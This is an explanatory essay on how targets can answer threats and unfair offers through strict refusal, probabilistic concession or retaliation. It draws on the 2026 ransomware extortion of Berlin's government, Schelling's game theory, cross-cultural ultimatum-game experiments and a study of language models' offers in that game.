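# Partial concession and retaliation as alternatives to never yielding to threats

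## Threats, refusal and what counts as an executed threat

Someone who makes a threat says they will do harm unless the other side meets a demand. The recipient can always yield to threats, never yield, or follow a policy somewhere in between. Always yielding attracts more threats, while never yielding means suffering the harm whenever someone makes a threat anyway and means it. The policies in between are meant to reduce both problems. Much of the theory dates from the Cold War, when strategists wanted to know how a state could make an enemy believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out, but it applies just as well to kidnappings, strikes and price wars.

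### A ransom demand in Berlin

In August 2026 an employee of Berlin's transport authority answered a phishing email, which let hackers into the state government's network, according to DW's *Cyberattack in Berlin* (2026). The hackers copied files for several days before the state noticed and cut two departments off from the rest of the network on 14 August. In late August Rhysida, a criminal group that has attacked public institutions since 2023, put the files up for auction, with bids starting at 30 bitcoin (about €2 million) and a countdown of roughly seven days, as Antoniuk reported in *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (2026). Mayor Kai Wegner publicly refused to pay on 28 August, according to the city's account, *Wegner and Spranger* (2026).

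The countdown ended on the afternoon of Friday 4 September, and the group published the whole dataset, as the city acknowledged that day in *Published Data* (2026). Coker's *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (2026) puts it at around 1.4 million files, which the group says include payroll data and home addresses of state employees. The employees and residents whose details are now on the dark web had no say in the refusal. According to The Next Web's *Berlin refused to pay. Now it runs four task forces* (2026), by 3 September Berlin had already set up a task force at the State Criminal Police Office, another in the transport department and a joint one across both departments, and had a crisis team and an outside legal adviser in place.

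### Threats, warnings and bluffs

The threatener is the party that makes the demand, and the target is the party that receives it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used the word "threat" only when the threatener declares that it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will shoot him is making a threat, because she would prefer not to shoot. Schelling proposed the word "warning" for cases like telling him that she will call the police, which she would want to do anyway. The distinction matters for a target choosing a policy, because a reputation for refusing gives nobody a reason to drop an act they would want to carry out anyway.

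A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats this as the threatener's main problem. The usual remedy is commitment, which means binding one's own later conduct. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation on carrying out the threat, handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on doing so, and driving too fast to stop. These change what the threatener will later want or be able to do, but they work only if the target notices them. A target can also commit itself, for instance by announcing its refusal so publicly that paying would be humiliating.

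A bluff is a threat that the threatener does not mean to carry out. A target loses nothing by refusing a bluff, but usually cannot tell beforehand whether a threat is a bluff.

Rhysida's demand doesn't quite fit these definitions. An offer to sell stolen files to the highest bidder is close to a warning, since the seller profits from the sale. Publishing the files for free earns the group nothing directly and gives away what it had just tried to sell. But it shows the next victim that the group carries out its threats, and in that respect the group's reputation served as its commitment.

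An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses. Rhysida's publication on 4 September counts. The theft in August and the interruption to housing-benefit applications when Berlin disconnected its own departments don't, because both came before any refusal. If Berlin had paid and Rhysida had published anyway, that would have been a broken promise, which is a risk of conceding rather than of refusing.

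Ordinary haggling also involves warning the other side what will happen if they refuse. Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, distinguishes haggling from extortion by what would have happened by default. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer where they started, without the goods, whereas an extorter who carries out the threat leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. The default is not always easy to identify, and people still dispute whether turning down an unfair offer is itself a threat.

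### Payoffs

Three outcomes matter most, and a few letters are enough to describe them.

| Outcome | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | n | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | g | −d |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −c | −h |

The target concedes with probability q. Always yielding is q = 1, and strict refusal, the policy of never conceding anything to a threat whatever the consequences, is q = 0. A threat is worth making only if g > n. Carrying it out must leave the threatener worse off than making no threat, so −c < n. The target loses something by conceding and more by suffering the harm, so h > d > 0. A bluffer who meets a refusal backs down, and both sides end up roughly where they began.

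Baumann gives a numerical example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Measured from their starting wealth, n is 0, g is 1,000, c is 500, d is 1,000 and h is 10,000. Considering this encounter alone, Bob saves $9,000 by paying if Alice would do as she says.

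### The case for strict refusal, and its price

Suppose everyone knows that Bob never pays. Alice then expects to lose $500 if she threatens him in earnest and nothing if she doesn't, so she leaves him alone. Bob's policy costs him nothing because he never has to act on it. In general, a threatener who is certain of a refusal compares −c with n and prefers n. But if Bob pays, other people learn that he pays, so, as Baumann notes, the true cost of giving in may be much larger than the sum demanded. This seems to be a large part of why so many people feel strongly that one shouldn't give in.

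The argument depends on the threatener knowing the policy, believing it, and caring about it. If any of these conditions fails, a strict refuser suffers h in full for every threat that still arrives and is meant. Schelling points out that obstinacy is useful only before the threatener has committed itself. After that, it can only make the bad outcome certain for both. Euronews' *Berlin cyberattack hackers leak highly sensitive data across dark web* (2026) describes the Berlin Senate's refusal as a matter of principle. Either the hackers did not know of the principle when they stole the files, so it could not deter them, or they knew and went ahead.

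The attackers may not have cared much who the victim was. Rhysida claims nearly 280 attacks, according to DW, and a group working at that rate could well treat refusals as a routine part of its business. An attacker from the same operation had hit the British Library in 2023, and the library also refused. A threatener is unresponsive if its decision to threaten does not depend on the target's policy, and strict refusal does not deter such a threatener.

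None of this makes Berlin's decision a mistake. Anyone can count the published files, but an attack that another group decided against because Berlin doesn't pay would leave no trace. Working out which policy leads to fewer executed threats therefore requires estimating how many threateners respond to policy.

### When extortion pays

Some situations are much more prone to extortion than others. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann gives three rough conditions on the payoffs, all of which have to hold to a fair degree. First, the threatener should have a lot to gain compared with what it can lose. Alice could gain $1,000 and lose $500. Second, the target should have little to gain from a successful refusal compared with what it risks. Bob would save $1,000 if Alice were bluffing and lose a further $9,000 if she weren't. Third, the harm should fall much more heavily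 on the target than on the threatener. Alice's button does twenty times as much damage to Bob as to her.

Baumann gives Bob a counterthreat, a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and supposes that he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Her cost c rises from 500 to 2,500 and his loss h from 10,000 to 11,000. Alice's ratio of gain to loss drops to a fifth of what it was, and pressing her button now costs Bob only 4.4 times as much as it costs her. The counterthreat makes extortion less attractive to Alice, but both lose more if she carries out her threat anyway.

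Carrying out a threat also affects how onlookers treat the threatener. They may fear and respect it more, or they may become less willing to trade with it. Baumann expects the second effect to be larger in most cases but is far from sure. Threats are pointless in a population where everyone refuses and is quick to punish extorters. But if victims don't act together, a threatener can extort them one at a time, and Baumann suggests ransomware as a possible example.

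If Alice and Bob can predict each other perfectly, two outcomes are equally consistent. Alice may foresee that Bob will refuse and so never threaten him, or she may bind herself to press the button if he refuses, and Bob, foreseeing this, gives in. Baumann finds no obvious way to choose between them. There is even an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better one can see, and has to respect, whatever the other has committed to. Much of the disagreement over how to answer threats stems from the question of who gets to commit first.

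### Two standard games

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Two players play it once, with $10 put up by an experimenter. The proposer offers the responder a share of the money. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Zero for each is the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no bargain.

A responder who cares only about money and takes the offer as given will accept $1, since $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer $1 and keep $9. If the proposer is convinced that the responder will turn down anything below $5, the best offer is $5. Likewise, a responder with a believable reputation for turning down anything below $9 would get $9, so either player can abuse the ability to commit.

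Similar situations come up whenever two people can deal only with each other. Say a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. A sale creates $3,000 of value, and any price between those figures leaves both better off. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the owner a tenth of the gain, the same proportion as $1 out of $10.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or keep going. The payoffs below are illustrative, and any numbers with the same ranking would work. Each cell lists driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

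| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so the game has two stable outcomes (pure-strategy Nash equilibria), in which neither driver would gain by changing course alone. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes the classic way to settle which driver swerves. One driver removes their own steering wheel, and the other then does best to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it and can still steer. Extortion has the same structure when the threatener has bound itself to do harm and the target has bound itself to refuse, and the executed threat corresponds to the crash.

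### Three policies between yielding and refusing

Probabilistic concession means conceding to a demand with a chosen probability q and refusing otherwise. The target tries to keep q below q*, the probability at which the threatener does equally well whether or not it makes the threat.

Under graded concession, the target accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its own. A party's fair share is what it would receive under the division the target considers fair. The aim is to ensure that nobody gains by demanding more than their fair share, while two parties with slightly different ideas of fairness can still reach a deal.

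Retaliation means harming the threatener in addition to refusing the demand. A target can retaliate only when the threatener carries out the threat, as Bob does with his button, or can punish the threatener for making a threat, even if the threatener never carries it out.

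## Conceding with a probability that makes threatening unprofitable

Alice has no reason to threaten Bob with her button unless she expects to gain from it. Bob can make threats unprofitable for her by refusing often enough, even if he doesn't refuse every time. If he concedes the rest of the time, fewer of the threats he still receives end in harm.

### The threshold probability

Suppose the target concedes with probability q and the threatener knows this. Suppose also that the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses. It gets g if the target concedes and −c otherwise, so on average a threat brings it

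qg − (1 − q)c

Not threatening brings it n. Threatening is therefore unprofitable when

qg − (1 − q)c < n

Collecting the terms in q gives q(g + c) < n + c, and so

q < q* = (n + c) / (g + c)

The numerator of the threshold probability q* is how much worse off the threatener is if it threatens, is refused and follows through than if it never threatens. The denominator is the difference between the threatener's best and worst payoffs. The target can concede more often if carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener, and less often if the demand is large.

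For Alice, n is 0, g is 1,000 and c is 500, so q* is one third. If Bob pays slightly less often than that and Alice knows it, she leaves him alone, just as she would if he never paid. If she makes a threat anyway and is willing to carry it out, he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses. Bob's counterthreat button raises her cost to $2,500, which raises q* to 5/7. He can therefore pay much more often, and his average loss falls to about $3,900, even though his worst case is now $11,000.

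In general, the policy saves the target q(h − d) on each threat made despite it. But q* doesn't depend on d or h, the target's own losses. If the threatener's payoffs are the same, someone facing death can't concede more often than someone facing a broken window without making the threat profitable.

### Lowball offers and committed drivers

The same formula covers unfair offers, with n as the proposer's fair share. In the ultimatum game with $10 to divide, a proposer who offers half gets $5, so n is 5. A proposer who offers $4 gets $6 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so g is 6, c is 0 and q* is 5/6. If the responder accepts $4 with slightly less than that probability, the proposer averages slightly less than $5. The responder averages about $3.33 from such offers, but would get nothing from them by always refusing.

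The difference is much larger in a game of chicken with a worse crash. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves gets −1, both get 0 if both swerve, and each loses 100 in a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which the target treats as the fair value. If the other driver commits to going straight instead, n is 2, g is 5 and c is 100, so q* is 102/105, a little over 97%.

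Against a committed driver, a target who swerves 97% of the time averages about −4, and the driver averages 1.85, less than the driver would have got from the coin. A target who never swerves gets −100 against a committed driver. A target who always swerves loses only 1 each time, but gives every driver a reason to commit.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, proposed a whole schedule of this kind. A responder who receives an offer of x dollars out of 10, with x below 5, accepts with probability

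(5 / (10 − x))^1.01

The exponent of 1.01 keeps the probability just under the threshold, and a little further under it as the offer gets worse. Nobody therefore gains by demanding more than the fair share, which makes the policy unexploitable. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can both capture all the available gains and give people no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky designed the schedule to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable, and acknowledged that nobody had derived it from a formal decision theory.

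A simpler schedule is to accept each offer with probability equal to the share offered, such as 40% for $4 out of $10. The proposer's average payoff is then highest at an even split, so this schedule is also unexploitable, but its rejections waste far more money.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's schedule: accept | Proposer averages | Responder averages | Share schedule: accept | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
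|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 40% | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 30% | $2.10 | $0.90 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 20% | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 10% | $0.90 | $0.10 |

Taken literally, the share schedule turns down half of all fair offers. A responder could fix that by accepting every offer of $5 or more and keeping the lower rates for the rest. The proposer would then lose $2.60 on average by offering $4 instead of $5, compared with about a cent under Yudkowsky's schedule. A one-cent loss is a very weak deterrent, which matters if the proposer can't observe the schedule precisely.

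### Honest disagreement about what is fair

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post about using the rule at work, questions why anyone should accept unfair offers at all. The commenter argues that publishing a probability of accepting them can't draw out a better offer than flatly refusing anything below half, and that it gives an over-optimistic proposer an excuse to try their luck.

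The first point is correct, but the two policies lead to different results when someone makes a low offer anyway, perhaps because they sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and each sincerely believes that their fair share is $60. If the first demands $60 and the second always refuses unfair terms, both get nothing. If the second accepts with a probability just under 40/60, they reach a deal about two times in three, and the first still averages less than the $40 that the second considers fair for them. Giving optimists an excuse is still a real drawback, and its size depends on how many of them there are.

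The idea grew out of a discussion of disagreements about fairness. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed graded concession in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, and a commenter suggested accepting unfair terms with some probability instead. In the commenter's example, a fair bargain is worth 12 to each side and failure is worth 8, but one side insists on terms worth 13 to itself and 11 to the other. If the other side accepts those terms 80% of the time, the side insisting on them averages exactly 12. Someone replied that this was exploitable, because the insisting side does as well as it would under the fair bargain while the other side does worse. The commenter answered that the acceptance rate could be a little lower, which would discourage unfair demands by making them worth less than the fair bargain to the side making them.

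Yudkowsky later wrote the rule into his online novel *planecrash*, where older children teach it to younger ones who are dividing twelve sweets. A child offered five sweets accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, and a child offered four accepts with a probability below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin. The passage, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts to a $10 split, stresses that a refusal isn't retaliation, since the low offer may be an honest mistake. The children roll a die and nobody takes offence, because they all know that everyone is following the same procedure. Outside the novel, few people would be refused without taking offence.

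### Extortion leaves little room to concede

An extorter who doesn't threaten usually leaves the target alone and gains nothing, so n is 0 and the threshold q* falls to c/(g + c). If a successful threat gains the extorter 10 and carrying it out loses the extorter 1, q* is 1/11, or about 9%. A target who concedes less often than that still suffers the harm from more than ten in every eleven sincere threats it receives. As c falls towards zero, so does q*, and the policy becomes strict refusal, so probabilistic concession helps the target least where extortion is most attractive. In chicken, the target could concede 97% of the time only because a crash was so bad for the threatener.

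With a ransom of €2 million, about the opening price for Berlin's files, q* would be about 1% if publishing the files cost the attackers the equivalent of €20,000 in risk and lost resale value. The cost of preparing a threat also counts if the attackers consider the victim's policy before they spend the money. If the break-in cost €100,000, q* would rise to about 6%. Once the attackers have the files, they can't recover that money, so the threshold for the ransom demand drops back to 1%.

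If publication strengthens the group's reputation enough, it may prefer publishing to leaving the victim alone. In that case −c is greater than n, the formula gives a negative number, and threatening is worthwhile even against a target who never concedes. Similarly, a lender may prefer repossessing a house to going without payments. A borrower who rolls a die to decide whether to pay doesn't deter that lender, and only changes how often they lose the house.

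Yudkowsky recommends offering $9 at most 55% of the time to a robot programmed to reject anything lower, because otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. This reasoning doesn't apply to things that nobody designed to extract a concession, so a farmer shouldn't turn down a field just because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The hard cases, which fall between these two, are threateners who made up their minds without considering the target's policy.

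### Schelling's randomized threats

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the threatener randomizes, not the target. Schelling starts by observing that someone who makes a promise has to carry it out if it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out if it fails. Promising too much is therefore wasteful, but threatening too much is usually harmless as long as the other side gives in. The main reason to scale a threat down is that it might fail.

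His model has two parties, one of which chooses whether to go ahead with some act. That party gains 1 if it goes ahead and the other doesn't punish it, and loses X if the other does. The punisher gets 1 if the first party refrains, 0 if the first party goes ahead unpunished and −Y if it has to punish the first party. If the punisher commits to punishing with probability π, going ahead is unprofitable when (1 − π) − πX < 0, which means π must exceed 1/(1 + X).

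Schelling then adds a probability P that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, for instance because the other side never hears of it or wants something different from what the punisher assumed. The punisher's average payoff is 1 − P − PπY, which falls as π rises, so the punisher does best with the smallest π that still deters. Suppose X is 4, Y is 9 and P is 20%. Threatening certain punishment gives an average payoff of −1, worse than the 0 from making no threat. Threatening to punish slightly more than 20% of the time gives an average payoff of about 0.44.

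The target of extortion can use the same calculation, where the act is making a threat and the punishment is refusing to concede. Refusing with probability π means conceding with probability 1 − π, so Schelling's minimum of 1/(1 + X) equals 1 − q*. His P becomes the chance that a threat arrives whatever the target's policy is. The target loses nothing by always refusing if P is zero, but once P is above zero, refusing more often than deterrence requires makes the target worse off. This is the best argument for probabilistic concession, and Schelling had worked out the mathematics by 1960.

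His analysis also exposes a weakness, which is that the threatener can randomize too. Alice only needs to commit to pressing her button with a probability just above 10%. Refusing then costs Bob slightly more than $1,000 on average, so paying is cheaper. Her own expected cost when he refuses falls from $500 to about $50, which lowers q* from one third to under 5%. Bob benefits somewhat because she now destroys his money in only about a tenth of the cases where he refuses, but he can concede far less often without making her threat profitable.

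A bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, so bluffing is profitable against anyone who concedes even occasionally. The derivation of q* assumes that the threatener is committed to following through. A target who can't tell committed threats from bluffs, and concedes to both at the same rate, will deter committed threateners but attract bluffers. Bluffs don't increase the number of threats carried out, but the target loses money each time it concedes to one.

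### How far below the threshold

To calculate q*, the target has to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose, but often it has only a rough idea. If g is 10 and c could be anything from 1 to 5, q* could be anywhere from 9% to 33%. The cautious choice is to use the lowest plausible value, and a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should not concede at all. Asking the threatener won't help much, because it has reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by carrying out the threat, which would raise the target's estimate of q*.

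There may also be no single threshold. Schelling contrasts two populations of burglars. In the first, some steal for money and are all deterred by the same risk of punishment, while the rest steal for fun and can't be deterred. In the second, burglars vary continuously in how much risk it takes to deter them, so every increase in risk deters a few more. If threateners resemble the second population, each increase in the target's concession rate attracts more of them, and the target has to weigh the extra threats against the harm it avoids by conceding.

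Threateners usually have to learn the target's policy from a limited record. Suppose Bob pays 32% of the time, just under his threshold of one third, and Alice has seen him respond to 25 earlier demands. There is about a two in five chance that he paid in more than a third of those cases, in which case she'll conclude that threatening him is worthwhile.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studied a related problem in security games, where a defender commits to guarding places with certain probabilities and an attacker sees only a finite number of the defender's past moves. In randomly generated games with five options on each side, the commitment that would be best against a perfectly informed attacker did very badly on average. Commitments designed to withstand the attacker's errors did much better, even when the attacker had seen a very large number of moves. The simulations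 didn't involve extortion, but the lesson applies here because a target that concedes with a probability just below q* relies on the threatener to estimate that probability accurately.

Another reason to keep a margin is that some targets concede more often than others. Yudkowsky imagines responders who accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, leaving the proposer $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair split. Some other responders are "doves", who accept $3 offers 90% of the time, leaving the proposer $6.30 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove and the proposer can't tell them apart, offering everyone $3 beats offering everyone $5. The firmer responders would have to reject $3 offers more often to remove that advantage, so whether a given q is low enough depends partly on what other targets do.

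### Repeated demands

A threatener who meets a refusal might simply ask again. If the responder rolls the die again each time, a proposer who can make the same $4 offer twice gets it accepted with probability 35/36 and averages $5.83, more than the fair $5. The responder can prevent this by rolling once per dispute and sticking to the result, or by keeping the total chance of conceding during the dispute below q*. The second approach means accepting each offer with a probability just under 59% if two attempts are allowed, or just under 45% if three are. Deciding what counts as the same dispute takes judgment, since a threatener can change the demand slightly and claim the dispute is new.

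Repeated threats are mainly a problem when the threatener can keep making them without carrying them out. If it carries out the threat after every refusal, it loses c each time, and a q that makes one threat unprofitable also makes ten unprofitable.

The proposer's option of going to someone else has a similar effect. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* notes that an unfair bargain must leave the other party worse off after counting their other opportunities, including the chance to get the same offer from someone else. In the ultimatum game, suppose a refused proposer can get a fair $5 from another partner at no cost. A refusal then costs the proposer nothing compared with being fair from the start, so q* falls from 5/6 to zero.

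### Proving that the draw was random

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its writer's attempt at the policy. The writer ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company. Before a year-end review, they told their boss how likely they were to stay after each outcome: 100% with the top rating, 90% with an average one, 70% with a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. The writer got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

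The boss didn't see the roll. The writer said that after a low number they would have wanted to look for another job before giving notice. More generally, when the roll requires refusal, the target would often prefer to concede, and a threatener who suspects this will assume that the true concession rate is higher than the published one. One employee and one roll can't show whether the schedule influenced the rating.

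The writer had suggested hashing the seed for a random number generator, a technical fix the boss thought unnecessary. The seed is a number that determines the outcome, and its hash doesn't reveal that number but would expose any later attempt to change it. For this to work against a suspicious opponent, each side should contribute a number, with the target publishing the hash of its own first. Otherwise the target could try seeds in private until it found one it liked.

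Schelling points out that a randomized commitment works only if the other side knows the odds but not the result of the draw when it chooses its own move. If a threatener could find out that today's draw was "concede", it would threaten today.

### Gambling with lives

A government that answers threats by lottery will face blame that a government with a fixed rule avoids. Berlin's mayor could defend refusing to pay as a matter of principle, but a mayor would have a much harder time announcing that a die roll had put employees' home addresses on the dark web, even if the policy spared more people over the years. Individuals face a similar problem. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* warns that outside a company used to quantitative risk, the employee would get a reputation for playing tricky games whenever they didn't get their way, and colleagues would subtly retaliate.

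Instead of randomizing publicly, a target could decide case by case and be hard to predict, as states sometimes are about how they would respond to an attack. It could then publish a record of how often it has conceded. But people's decisions tend to follow patterns that an opponent can learn to exploit, and a record is informative only if the target receives many threats.

The target doesn't always need to randomize. In Schelling's model, threatening the full punishment with 50% probability has much the same effect as threatening half the punishment for certain. Randomizing is mainly useful when the thing at stake can't be divided, such as a single hostage. An employer facing a strike can offer part of a pay rise, and the union can stop work for a day instead of a month.

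For those cases, letting chance decide who bears a burden at least has a precedent. Schelling mentions choosing conscripts by lottery, which shares the obligation equally even though only some people have to serve. A lottery over ransom demands would similarly spread the burden of deterrence among the people criminals happen to target. Strict refusal imposes that burden on all of them, though a politician would probably still find strict refusal easier to defend.

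## How often people and language models reject unfair offers

A proposer who can't tell responders apart faces the same odds whether each responder decides at random or has a fixed minimum that differs from person to person. If 30% of people always reject $3 out of $10 and the rest always accept it, a stranger will accept $3 with 70% probability, just as if everyone accepted it 70% of the time. A population can therefore make unfair offers unprofitable without anyone knowing about probabilistic concession or having to prove that they randomized honestly.

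The average minimum matters less than how widely the minimums are spread. If every responder's minimum is $2.50, the proposer can offer $2.50 and keep $7.50. Suppose instead that half of responders accept any offer, even $0, and the other half insist on at least $5. The average minimum is still $2.50, but any offer below $5 fails half the time, so a proposer can't average more than $5 by making one.

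If an even split is fair, the threshold q* implies that more than one in six responders must refuse an offer of $4, and more than four in nine must refuse $1. Among responders, only those who refuse lose money from the rejections, while the others benefit from the better offers that result.

### Kenyan farmers and American students

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports results from the ultimatum game and two related games, played with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers in Tanzania, wage workers in Accra and students in the United States. Outside the United States, the sum to be divided was a day's local wage. Proposers could offer any multiple of 10% of the sum. Before hearing the offer, each responder had to say which of the possible offers they would accept, and these answers were binding.

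CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives acceptance rates from this study for Kenyan farmers and US students. The table compares them with the minimum rate each offer needs to avoid being unprofitable, and shows the average share of the whole sum a proposer would earn.

| Offer | Unprofitable if accepted less than | Farmers accept | Proposer averages | Students accept | Proposer averages |
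|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| 30% | 71% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 10% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the farmers, the most profitable offer is 40%. They reject anything lower far more often than they need to in order to deter it, but hardly anyone refuses 40%, so a proposer who offers it earns about eight percentage points more than with an even split. CORE Econ also gives the farmers' acceptance rate for this offer as 89%, which would reduce the gain to about three points but still leave 40% as the best offer. The students are easier to exploit, because every offer from 10% to 40% earns the proposer more than an even split, and 30% earns the most.

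In both groups, the most common offer was also the most profitable. Proposers may have been good at guessing what others would accept, or they may have had the same idea of what was fair.

Henrich and colleagues found large differences between populations. The most profitable offer was 10% of the money in eight populations and 50% in two. In five populations, fewer than 15% of responders would reject a 10% offer, so a proposer who made one could expect to keep more than three quarters of the money. *Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* lists the average minimum acceptable offer for each group, which ranged from about 6% among Samburu herders to 38% among Gusii farmers, both in Kenya. Sex, age, education, income, wealth and household size explained little of the variation between populations.

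In six of the 14 non-student populations, people also rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers became more generous. These rejections had nothing to do with deterring greed. Some people told the researchers that the offer was too much to accept.

### Other experiments

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, points to several experiments in which responders rejected low offers so often that proposers earned less on average the less they offered, which made an even split the most profitable choice. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports a similar pattern. Its participants accepted 81% of offers of 40% of the money, 58% of offers of 30%, 38% of offers of 20% and 27% of offers of 10%. A proposer would average just under 49% of the money by offering 40% and slightly more than 49% by offering half. The exact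 figures may not carry over to the standard game, because the sample was small and the experimenters modified the game by varying which player had contributed more.

In a brain-imaging study, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, participants rejected 57% of offers of €3 out of €10, 76% of offers of €2 and 88% of offers of €1. These rates are well above what is needed to make such offers unprofitable. But the study's published figures don't include an offer of €4, the kind of mildly unfair offer that both the farmers and the students failed to make unprofitable.

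Larger collections of experiments only partly show which unfair offers are profitable. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. An offer of 40% that is accepted 84% of the time earns the proposer an average of 50.4%, almost exactly the break-even point. The match is probably a coincidence, since the 16% covers everything from even splits, which people almost always accept, to very low offers, which they often reject. *Social preferences across different populations*, which analyses 96 results, states that most recipients reject offers of 20% or less. That would make such offers unprofitable, but it doesn't show whether offers of 30% or 40% are profitable.

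Some people make unfair offers even where those offers lose money. Rotemberg notes that this continues after players have had several rounds to learn the game, and suggests that some proposers enjoy the gamble. A target choosing a policy therefore has reason to expect some unfair demands whatever the acceptance rate.

### When people become firmer or softer

Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against strangers. With experience, responders rejected low offers more often and accepted high offers more often. They were also slightly less likely to accept a given offer if the previous proposer had offered more.

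Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept offers when they had to state their answer to each possible offer beforehand, as responders did in the 15-population study. This suggests that people who set a policy before a demand arrives will choose a tougher one than they would follow on the spot. The experimenters held responders to their answers, but outside the laboratory people would have to stick to the policy without anyone enforcing it.

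In an experiment described by CORE Econ, individual responders rejected offers less often when they had to compete. The proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer was 26%, down from 43% with a single responder. A responder who refuses in this game may get nothing while the proposer still does well.

Competition would weaken deterrence even if nobody changed their behaviour. Just over half of the Kenyan farmers accepted an offer of 30%, which made the offer unprofitable against one farmer. If two farmers decided independently at that rate, there would be a 77% chance that at least one accepted, and the proposer would keep 54% of the money on average. Each farmer would have to accept less than about 47% of the time to make the offer unprofitable again. A threatener has a similar advantage if they can choose among several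 victims, or make the same demand of several people who could each pay.

### Offers worth a year's income

The threshold q* is the same for $10 as for $10,000, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. But people reject offers less often when the sums are large enough. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in Indian villages with sums that differed by a factor of 1,000, and found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

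The largest sum to be divided was 20,000 rupees, or about $410, slightly more than an average year's income in the area, according to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*. Very low offers are normally rare, so the experimenters encouraged them by telling proposers that the rational choice was the smallest possible positive offer. Almost all offers were below 30% of the sum. A summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that responders rejected only one of the 24 offers at the highest stakes. At the next-highest stakes, about a month's income, they rejected more than a quarter.

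More than nine of those 24 responders would have had to reject a 20% offer to make it less profitable than an even split. The sample is small, but if the true rejection rate had been as high as a quarter, the chance of seeing at most one rejection would have been less than 1%. It is easy to see why the villagers accepted, since a fifth of a year's income is more than two months' earnings, which is far more to give up to make a point than a fifth of a day's wage. Even with a month's income at stake, a 20% offer that a quarter of people reject earns the proposer 60% of the money on average.

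Smaller increases have less consistent effects. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* describes an experiment in Indonesia in which multiplying the sum by 40 didn't change what proposers offered, and another in which multiplying it by 50 lowered the smallest offer that responders would accept. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that the size of the sum had almost no effect on ultimatum offers. Proposers don't seem to take much advantage of larger stakes unless someone suggests it to them, but a kidnapper or a ransomware group would probably do so unprompted.

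### Language models as proposers and responders

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the same game to six language models, with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They asked each model to play for itself or to advise a human, against a human or another AI, and repeated each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time. The model had to name a division when it was the proposer and the lowest share it would accept when it was the responder. Five models were small enough to run on a laptop and the other was GPT-5 mini, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

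| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
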